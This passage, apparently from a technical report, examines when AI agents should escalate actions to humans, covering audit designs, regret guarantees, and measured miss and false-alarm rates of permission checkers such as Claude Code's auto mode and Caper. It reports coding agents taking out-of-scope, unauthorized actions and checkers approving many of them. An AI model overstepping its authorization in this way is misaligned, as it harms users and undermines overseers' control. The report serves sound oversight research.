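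A more philosophical worry is that tiny probabilities of huge losses can dominate the decision. Suppose someone argues that any command has a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off events that cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1,000, so the rule escalates every command, and nobody could refute the estimate from logs. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff would avoid it, but could also discard a real risk of one in a thousand if that risk is made up of a thousand separate risks of one in a million.

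It is better to limit the loss, H, because engineers can often reduce H more easily than they can estimate the probability p. An agent whose credentials work only on a test database can't delete the live one, and a tested backup lets engineers restore a destroyed database in an afternoon.

Where they can't, a hard rule is the best answer. The organisation lists the irreversible actions and requires a person's approval for each, whatever the model estimates. If 500 of the 100,000 commands in the running example are irreversible, reviewing them all costs $5,000, half the cost of one miss. This is consistent with the cost rule, because when no believable estimate would bring an action below its threshold, calculating one each time only adds a chance of error. However, a list of commands won't catch a deletion hidden inside a setup script, so the check should sit where the effect happens, for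 example in a database that refuses to delete live tables without a second approval. A hard rule also fails if the reviewer approves commands without reading them.

The stated costs can be wrong too. Elkan found an incoherent set of costs in a widely used dataset on German bank loans. It gave a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although refusing brings the bank the same cash either way. By Elkan's accounting, two groups of customers should differ by 8 units, but with these costs they differed by only 6. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, but a similar one in an escalation policy can change decisions. A builder might enter $0 for a caught harm because escalating was correct, forgetting that the review still cost $10. This hardly matters if a missed harm costs $10,000, but if it costs $20, the error lowers the threshold for escalating from 50% to 33%.

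Most errors will be bad guesses about H. If a company sets H at a tenth of the true loss, it acts on some cases where acting costs up to $100 and a review would have cost $10. If it sets H at ten times the true loss, it wastes at most $9 on each extra review. Guessing high is therefore safer for any single case, but it may affect many more cases. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) recommends estimating losses from data, along with the probabilities, when losses vary and nobody knows them in advance. A builder can also rerun last month's cases at half and at double the stated loss, then ask the people responsible about the decisions that change.

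## How can the missing outcomes be collected without causing harm?

The easiest way to start filling the gaps in the log is to review some of the cases that the policy would have handled alone.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the builder picks a small share of those cases by chance and sends each one to a careful reviewer before the action runs. The log should record the odds of selection, because a case picked with odds of 1 in 100 represents 100 similar cases. The builder can then weight each case correctly later, even if the audit rules have changed.

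In the running example, a policy that copies the log perfectly acts on 97,000 cases, 86 of them costly. A 1% audit reviews 970 of these cases and finds 0.86 costly ones on average, or about one for every 100,000 cases the policy handles. It has a 42% chance of finding none. The reviews cost $9,700, but each harm they stop saves $10,000, so the net cost is about $1,100 on average.

That assumes auditors recognize danger when they see it. If they caught only 13.6% of costly cases, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the audit would find one costly case in about 850,000. People are most likely to miss targets when targets are rare, and almost everything an auditor sees is harmless. Auditors therefore need more time per case than someone answering a permission prompt, and probably a second reader.

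When an auditor stops a command, the log records the auditor's judgement but not what the command would have done. Running the command on a disposable copy of the system can supply that outcome, if the copy is close enough to the real system.

### Auditing riskier cases more often

A risk model can direct the same number of reviews to cases that are more likely to be costly. In the example, the 10,000 cases with the highest estimated risk contain 80 of the 100 costly ones, and people escalated 1,000 of them. If those 1,000 include all 14 costly cases that people caught, the copying policy acts on the other 9,000, of which 66 are costly, and on 88,000 lower-risk cases, of which 20 are costly.

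| Riskier cases audited | Other cases audited | Reviews | Costly cases found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 970 | 0.9 | 42% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 978 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 988 | 6.6 | 0.1% |

The last design finds nearly eight times as many costly cases as the uniform audit. But only 88 of its reviews go to cases the model rates as safe, which is where the costly cases it misses are. A costly case found there would count as 1,000, so a single find could greatly change any estimate of the miss rate. The middle design is probably the better choice. In any design, every kind of case should have some chance of being picked, because reweighting can't make up for cases the audit could never have picked.

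According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US Internal Revenue Service carried out about 13,000 to 15,000 research audits a year between 2006 and 2011. It uses them to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train the model that selects returns for ordinary audits. It does not use the ordinary audits, which target risky returns, for either purpose. The 2006 research sample contained more than its share of returns with large corrections, so the results had to be weighted to avoid overstating underpayment. Weighting reduced the average correction from $2,258 to $964.

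Disagreement between candidate policies can also guide an audit. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) keeps a set of policies that fit the data so far. It is more likely to consult an expert about a case when these policies' training losses differ more, and it weights each answer by the inverse of the probability of requesting it. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. That study already had the correct answers and lacked only the experts' performance. For an escalation policy, disagreement alone is a risky guide, since all the candidates may wrongly classify a leaked access token as harmless.

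### Trying every option in a simulator

Audits add escalations, so they show little about what would have happened if the system had acted on a case that people stopped. A builder can run both choices in a simulator, where mistakes cause no real damage.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a test environment for language-model agents that use software tools. They stopped agents at 1,036 decision points and copied the environment once for each available option. The options were to ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. In each copy the agent had to take the chosen option for one turn and could then continue as it liked. This produced 3,115 outcomes, each with a score of

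utility = task success − interaction cost − critical error.

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorization. This formula penalizes it no more than failing the task, whereas in the running example the loss from a miss is a thousand times the loss from a review.

The researchers used these scores to train SURE-Act, a small model that chooses among the options for the agent. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it raised the overall ToolSandbox scores of agents of three sizes by 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025. For the two smaller agents, the 95% confidence intervals include zero after accounting for the limited variety of tasks.

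SURE-Act helped only when it intervened sparingly. The version that kept control throughout overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and scored 0.071 lower than the agent alone. The final version permanently returns control to the agent after proposing the same option three times in a row, and it intervened at about 23% of decision points. The training data partly explain the difference, because each score describes one forced turn followed by the agent's own choices rather than a run with constant interruptions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) similarly finds that even perfect prediction of failures would gain only 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent partway through itself does some harm.

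With the final version of SURE-Act, critical errors also rose in every comparison that reports them, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The overall score still improved because the agents completed more of their tasks. A builder who looked only at that score would have deployed a controller that increases the errors an escalation policy is meant to prevent.

It is hard to tell how much the branching data contributed even to task success. At individual decision points in unfamiliar tasks, SURE-Act chose no better than a rule that always picks the same option. The labels were also unstable, since the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points when Liu and colleagues repeated the branching.

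Liu and colleagues also tried to use a second environment, but the attempt failed. To save time, they stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns. However, the scoring program gave zero to any run that had not ended by itself. Handing the task to a person ended the run, so it was the only option that could score above zero. The models trained on these labels handed the task over in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers attributed this to the scoring and drew no conclusion from it about the method.

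### How a ranking loss can ignore rare harm

Part of SURE-Act's training uses a ranking loss, which compares two options at the same decision point and penalizes the model for preferring the one that turned out worse. Let D be the amount by which the first option beat the second in one trial, and d the model's prediction of D. The loss is

max(0, |D| − sign(D) × d).

Suppose the model starts at d = 0 and raises its prediction slightly. The loss falls by the same amount in every trial the first option won, whether by $10 or $10,000, and rises by that amount in every trial it lost. The best prediction therefore favors whichever option wins more often.

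Liu and colleagues prove this and give an example in which D is 0.9 with a probability of 11% and −0.1 with a probability of 89%. The first option is better by 0.01 on average, but the loss is lowest at d = −0.1, which favors the second.

With the running example's costs, the error is much larger. For a command with a 1% risk of harm, escalating instead of acting saves $9,990 one time in a hundred and wastes $10 the other 99 times, so it saves $90 on average. But the ranking loss is lowest when the estimated saving is −$10, which would be correct if the command carried no risk. Under this loss, escalation ranks above acting only when the risk is above 50%, the same cutoff that imitation learning produces.

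The ranking loss improved SURE-Act's choices on the kinds of task used during development. But critical errors occurred in 3–5% of those branches, and each counted no more than a failed task. For rare, severe harms, a squared-error loss is safer because it trains the model to predict the average outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest using this loss to predict the difference between two options directly, though they have not tested the idea. A builder could also average many branches before ranking the options, but if a command has a 1% risk of harm, there is a 37% chance that 100 branches will show none.

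### Learning only from escalated cases

Online methods update the policy as cases arrive. Several recent methods assume that the correct answer becomes known only when an expert looks at the case. Researchers judge these methods by regret, which is how much more loss they incur while learning than a good policy that knew the facts from the start.

*Online Decision Mediation*, by Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, describes software that checks a trainee doctor's diagnoses. The software can accept a diagnosis, replace it with its own or ask a senior doctor, and only asking reveals the right answer. A policy that always takes the option that looks best in the short term can get stuck, because once it is wrongly confident about some kind of patient, it stops asking about them. Standard exploration methods, which try every option now and then, waste most of their experiments on accepting or replacing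 diagnoses.

The researchers' method, UMPIRE, lowers the penalty for asking a question when the answer is likely to reduce the model's uncertainty. In a test on 2,000 patients from an Alzheimer's study, with a simulated trainee, UMPIRE wrongly accepted 90 diagnoses. A policy that asked equally often but at random wrongly accepted 128, and one that never explored wrongly accepted 305. UMPIRE assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that the possible diagnoses are about equally common, so it would need changes to handle rare cases where mistakes are especially harmful.

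The two-threshold method H2T2 can assign different losses to different errors. In *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues pair a small model on a device with a larger one on a server. The device answers "no" when its score is below the lower threshold and "yes" when it is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to the server. It also sends a random share ε of the clear cases as an audit. If one of these reveals an error, the method counts it as 1/ε errors, so at a share of 1% each error counts as 100. The method keeps a running total of the loss each pair of thresholds would have incurred and gradually moves toward pairs with lower totals.

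Expert answers can also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose doubtful answers wait in a queue for an expert. Its method, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. The estimate starts at zero, which favors escalation, and becomes less cautious as reviews come back. The method also accounts for the delay that each new case causes for later ones. A version that used the plain average instead could overestimate accuracy after a few lucky answers, stop escalating, and so never receive the reviews that would correct the estimate.

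The caution helped on medical exam questions, where a model's confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. Even when all 20 of a model's attempts agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. A policy that treated this confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of KL-PBD.

However, caution is expensive at low thresholds. With the running example's costs and 100,000 cases, KL-PBD's formula requires about 14,000 reviews without a single harm at each level of confidence before the policy would act alone, which comes to $140,000 per level.

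### What the regret guarantees cover

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) gives a third guarantee of this type, for a hospital that can either test a patient or predict the result. In the table, T is the number of cases and K is the number of confidence levels.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| H2T2 | Regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), compared with the best fixed pair of thresholds | Cases come from one unchanging source, and the larger model is always right |
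| KL-PBD | Regret grows roughly as √(K × T) at worst, compared with a policy that knows the model's accuracy at each level | Cases come from one unchanging source, experts are always right, and all errors cost the same |
| Baharav and colleagues | The overall error rate very probably stays below a set limit throughout, with about √T more tests than necessary | Risk follows a logistic model, and tests are always right |

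In all three, the extra cost or testing per case shrinks toward zero as cases accumulate, but this can be very slow when harms are rare. Suppose a guarantee allows √T extra misses over T cases. After 100,000 cases it allows 316, but only 100 costly cases have occurred, so a policy that never escalates would satisfy it. H2T2's guarantee is just as weak here. With scores stored in 8 bits and the example's costs, the exploration share that minimizes its regret bound stays above 100% until the policy has handled about 5 million cases.

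The limit in Baharav and colleagues' method applies to all errors combined, so in the running example a policy that never escalates would meet a 1% limit.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to ordinary regret because it permits mistakes of any size as long as the average shrinks. They instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so that one disaster can't be averaged away. They prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

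Their more hopeful result needs two conditions. The mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation must be likely to be safe in similar ones. The learner can then ask for help less and less often, while the total risk of catastrophe it adds to the mentor's approaches zero. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also has the learner act alone in familiar situations and ask in the rest. The condition about similar situations is the weak point for coding agents, because a setup script with hidden malicious code can look almost identical to a safe one. The method also doesn't correct the mentor's mistakes, since the learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

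### Labelling with hindsight

A builder can also learn more from finished runs by having someone who knows how each run ended mark the step where an intervention would have helped. This suits coding agents, whose mistakes often take time to show. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs in which half had made the decisive error by step 7, while the first visible failure came around step 16.

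Zhao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.5, label proposed actions while it could see what happened afterward. Following human-written guidelines, it marked each action as one to allow, send back to the agent with advice, or pause for a human. Human reviewers then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570, about a quarter, often because the agent could have recovered alone or was already fixing the problem. The review concentrated on unnecessary interventions, so it could easily miss actions labeled "allow" that someone should have stopped.

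Zhao and colleagues used the labels to train HiSentinel, a small model that uses only information available before an action runs. With its help, one coding agent solved 22 of 50 software problems instead of 15. They judged 109 of its 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The results are encouraging for task completion, but the test did not measure how often HiSentinel prevented rare, serious damage.

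The main danger is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Suppose two users approve the same risky command, and it destroys data for only one of them. An annotator who knows both outcomes may mark the first approval as an obvious mistake and the second as fine, although both users took the same risk. A model trained on such labels learns to treat the second approval as safe, when that user was only lucky. Each run also shows only one outcome, so the annotator has to guess what an intervention would have changed.

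Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by grading HiSentinel's interventions only on what was known at the time. Annotators who label training data could likewise mark each step before they see the ending and again afterward. Where the two labels differ, the builder can check whether the ending revealed an overlooked warning sign or only bad luck.

### Why experiments should add reviews

The most direct way to learn what happens without a review is to skip some reviews at random. The risk-based policy in the running example escalates 10,000 cases, of which 80 are costly. Skipping review for a random 1% of them would save $1,000 and cause $8,000 of damage on average. Sending 100 extra cases to a reviewer would cost $1,000 and cause no damage beyond the delay.

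The main objection, ahead of money, is that the harm from a skipped review often falls on someone who never agreed to the experiment, such as a customer whose records disappear. The pneumonia researchers ruled out random assignment for similar reasons. Deliberately leaving dangerous cases unescalated is rarely acceptable, so exploration should favor escalating extra cases.

Extra reviewing still can't show how many of the commands that people always stop would have been harmless, but this gap usually leads only to some needless reviews. If the burden becomes too great, a company can test the commands on copies, or relax the rule first for actions it can easily undo.

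Extra escalation can itself cause harm. More than half of the research tax audits between 2006 and 2011 changed nothing, but the taxpayers still had to go through them. At a child-welfare hotline, investigating a random sample of closed calls would send officials to the homes of families who had done nothing wrong. Having a second screener read the notes from those calls would be much less intrusive, but it would only provide another opinion, not show whether the child was safe.

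## How do language-model agents decide when to escalate?

Researchers trained small models, some on CowCorpus and others for SURE-Act, to decide when an agent should stop. Many agents have no such component, so the language model doing the task also decides whether to escalate. Some coding products give this decision to a second model that checks each action before it runs.

### Thresholds that nobody set

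DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure eight language models need to be before they act. The models come from four families, and all are weaker than the best models of late 2026. In the four main tasks, which use records of human decisions, the models predict whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender will approve a loan, whether people will label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer will rate higher.

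In each test, the model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The case included a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By comparing cases with different hints, the researchers estimated what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column below converts this threshold to a cost ratio using the cost rule.

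| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half of cases even if its predictions were always right.

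The prompts in this test gave no costs, so no threshold is wrong in itself. But the thresholds of the two GPT-5 models differ by 38 percentage points, and larger models are not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change its escalation policy without noticing. The six models with thresholds below 100% all act as if an error costs at most about 13 times as much as a review. In the running example, an error costs 1,000 times as much.

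The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The inference is rough because it assumes that only this estimate affects how often a model escalates, and some models escalated unevenly as the hints changed.

An accurate average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in an escalation policy, because the policy applies its threshold to each case separately.

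### Learning the arithmetic without the probability

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They also tested the effect of having the model reason at greater length before answering. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
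|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen because it improved the model's predictions but also made it escalate less. These scores treat needless and missed escalations as equally bad, so they are weak evidence of how the models would perform if a missed escalation were much worse than a needless one.

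Fine-tuning Qwen on step-by-step examples worked better. The examples show how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate and multiply it by the cost ratio. If the result is above 1, the model escalates. With an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 20, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so it escalates. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3–100% of tests, including the film task, which was not in its training data.

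Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually a figure between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, it was right only 48–68% of the time. The made-up figures caused fewer errors at high cost ratios, where escalating is nearly always correct. With the running example's costs, a model that always assumed 80% accuracy would escalate all 100,000 cases.

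The model therefore learned the arithmetic from training but got the probability from the hint. The hard part of an escalation policy is getting that probability, which worked examples of the cost rule do not provide.

The study also defines a correct answer as one that matches the recorded human choice. On the loan task, a model is marked wrong if it rejects an applicant whom the lender approved, even if that person never repays. For a permission prompt, the equivalent hint would be that users approve 97% of commands like this one. That figure estimates how likely a user is to approve the command, but not how likely the command is to be harmless.

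### Predicting what a user would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn permissions from users' past choices. About 200 people decided which data an imaginary assistant could share, such as a passport number with a travel-booking tool. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no just once and be asked again next time. A language model then used each person's earlier answers, and those of similar people, to predict how that person would answer new requests.

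The model correctly predicted people's decisions 85.1% of the time. Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time, since people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data. The model's accuracy rose to 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. For a user with no recorded answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting "allow". Answers to one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

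The model predicted "allow" for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which is the more relevant figure for rare harmful requests. Even this error rate comes from data in which 31% of the answers were refusals, whereas only 0.1% of the cases in the running example are costly. Wu and colleagues also kept only the "always" and "never" answers, leaving out those from people who wanted to be asked again. Those answers were requests for escalation, and they made up more than half of all answers about data that the task needed.

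The model also learns from choices people made by mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed the data it requested, they shared it about 78% of the time. However, the model's errors on the most sensitive data were mostly cautious. It predicted a refusal for 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people had allowed.

If its error rates carried over to the running example, where people escalated 14 of the 100 costly cases, the model would catch about 12 of those 14. It would also stop about 13 of the 86 that people approved, because it stops about 15% of everything people approve. It would miss the other 75 costly cases and raise nearly 17,000 false alarms. The total cost would be about $920,000, slightly more than the $890,000 for a perfect copy of the log.

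### A classifier that follows written rules

The classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode follows written instructions instead of predicting what the user would choose. The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible destruction, sending internal data outside the company and bypassing review, along with a few exceptions. The classifier must also check whether the user's own words authorize the action. For example, a request to clean up branches does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them. Organizations can add rules and name the systems they trust.

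Many routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to a retry rather than a human review.

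The table gives Anthropic's results from March 2026.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent goes beyond what the user authorized while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it.

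The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. If these rates held in the running example, it would let through about 10 additional costly cases, with losses of $104,000, and avoid about 8,100 false alarms. It would be worth using only if each false alarm cost more than about $13. A retry probably costs less than that, although the second stage would be easier to justify if costly actions were rarer or less damaging.

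The 17% figure is also imprecise, because with only 52 actions the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Rules written in advance avoid copying people's approvals, but a test set collected this way still depends on what people notice.

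### Tests on ambiguous requests

Other researchers have tested auto mode on requests that leave the agent's authority unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove code branches. For each request, fixed rules determine which items the agent may change. An action that affects anything else is out of scope, regardless of how much damage it would do.

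Auto mode approved 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, some of which never reached its classifier. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so its decisions did almost nothing to separate the two.

When requests involved higher-risk systems, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. A checker should be more cautious when more is at stake, but here the extra caution raised the rate of stopping authorized work more than the rate of stopping out-of-scope actions.

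In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests in November on newer versions of three products.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

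Each product blocked out-of-scope actions and authorized ones at rates so similar that the difference could be due to chance. The products are hard to compare because each checker judged only the actions its own agent had proposed. Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions and Claude Code's only 24, so the amount of harm depends on the agent as well as the checker. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also found that agents given vague instructions consistently went beyond what the user intended.

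### Why the miss rates differ so much

Claude Code's checker has very different miss rates on different tests.

| Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements (Anthropic, August) | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues, November) | 54% |
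| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues, April) | 70.3% |

Product updates explain some of the variation, but how the researchers chose the actions probably matters more. A command that sends a password to an unknown website looks dangerous whatever the user asked for. In AmPermBench, the right and wrong targets can be two jobs with nearly identical names, so the command to cancel either one looks the same. Ji and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to a difference in workload.

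The tests also use different definitions of a miss. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had looked up. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. No checker had access to that rule, so these misses partly measure how incomplete the requests were.

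A missing rule doesn't fully justify a checker's failure to escalate, because it is a good reason to escalate. Of the AmPermBench actions that auto mode's classifier reviewed, 57% were out of scope. At that rate, a $10 review is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than about $18. A checker that can't determine whether an action is authorized should escalate it unless the possible damage is trivial.

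Whether an agent escalates also depends partly on chance. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### Stating what the agent may do

Stronger models did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's decisions to a more capable model, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and for Qwen Code from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer during the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

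Adding the missing rule to the request worked much better. One such rule allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named component. The researchers then had each checker judge the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
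| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which could not have been achieved by moving a threshold. The three agents also improved, and none proposed an out-of-scope action when they redid all 128 tasks with the scope stated.

More information about the targets helped the checker only when the scope was stated, because a detail such as who owns a file is useful only if it affects what the agent may do. Across ten model settings, showing the checker the results of earlier commands raised the average miss rate from 58% to 62% under the original requests, but lowered it from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated.

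Some of the remaining misses may be reasonable decisions. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of them, usually because it rated the possible damage as small or reversible. The cost rule would support those approvals if the damage really was small, but AmPermBench counts every unauthorized change as an error.

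The scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own, and they may not want to decide in advance. In Yan's study, people setting standing rules for an assistant chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. An organization could write the most important limits itself, such as which databases an agent may change, and let users decide the rest case by case.

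### Looking at what a command does

A stated scope doesn't help if the checker can't predict what a command will do. The same command to rebuild a project can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the effects fit the request. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and returns the reason to the agent.

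The tests used SABER, a set of 682 development tasks that can lead to harm, and 102 new tasks in which a requested tool also destroys a file. Each of the 102 had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | No approval | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Destructive-tool tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
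| Harmless twins blocked | n/a | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The auto mode results come from Claude Code with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so they do not measure the product as Anthropic supplies it. Using that model makes the comparison with Caper fairer, because Caper used the same model to judge commands.

The most useful comparison varies only the evidence given to Caper's checker. Without a record of effects, the checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins of dangerous tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When a model predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the checker still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the checker had observed effects, harm was 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The checker could tell dangerous commands from safe ones when it had observed effects, but was cautious about both when it had predictions.

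This evidence is also cheap, raising the computing cost per task on SABER from $0.017 to $0.019, compared with $10 for a human review. But it is available only for effects that an isolated environment can contain and reverse, so a payment or a message to a customer needs approval before it leaves the system.

### When the person approves anyway

Even when a model escalates the right actions, a person still has to decide whether to approve them. In another part of Yan's experiment, a language model reviewed the assistant's 18 actions in advance and escalated 10, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. But the 44 people who received the escalations approved them 46% of the time.

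Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since 37 of the 44 people allowed the harmless call to the airport. But 19 also let the assistant read private messages that the task did not require. The prompts described each action in plain language but did not indicate whether it went beyond the task. Adding that information might have changed some decisions, but Yan did not test this.

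## How can errors that almost never occur be measured?

Measuring a low miss rate takes many costly cases. If a test has n costly cases and no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. As with the Neyman–Pearson caps, a builder therefore needs about 300 costly cases without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

At a base rate of 0.1%, it takes about 300,000 ordinary cases to find 300 costly ones. Labeling them all at $10 each would cost $3 million, and the labelers would have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly marked one harmless case in a thousand as costly, the test set would contain about 300 false costly cases alongside the 300 real ones. A policy that escalated all the real ones and correctly acted on the false ones would appear to miss half of all costly cases.

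A builder who only wants a rough estimate needs fewer labels, but still a lot. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that for a miss rate m, a base rate b and a standard error w,

labels needed ≈ m × (1 − m) / (w² × b).

To measure a miss rate of about 20% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the builder needs 64 costly cases, which means 64,000 labels at a base rate of 0.1%. Measuring an accuracy of 90% with the same standard error takes only 36 labels, because every case counts towards accuracy.

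### Intervals for small tests

The range of 9% to 30% given earlier for Anthropic's 52-case test, which had 9 misses, is a Wilson interval. The textbook 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from 7% to 28%, but the Wilson interval suits small samples better. For k misses in n cases, the Wilson interval is

[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84).

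The textbook formula fails when there are no misses, because it gives a standard error of zero and therefore an interval of zero width. With no misses in 52 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 6.9%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the test results, doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no results contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% at both sizes.

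All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. If a test set of 300 commands is 10 commands reworded 30 times each, it may provide little more information than 10 cases. With no misses, the upper limit is 1% for 300 independent cases but 26% for 10. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also gives unreliable intervals in small tests, and suggested a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ.

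### Metrics that improve while misses rise

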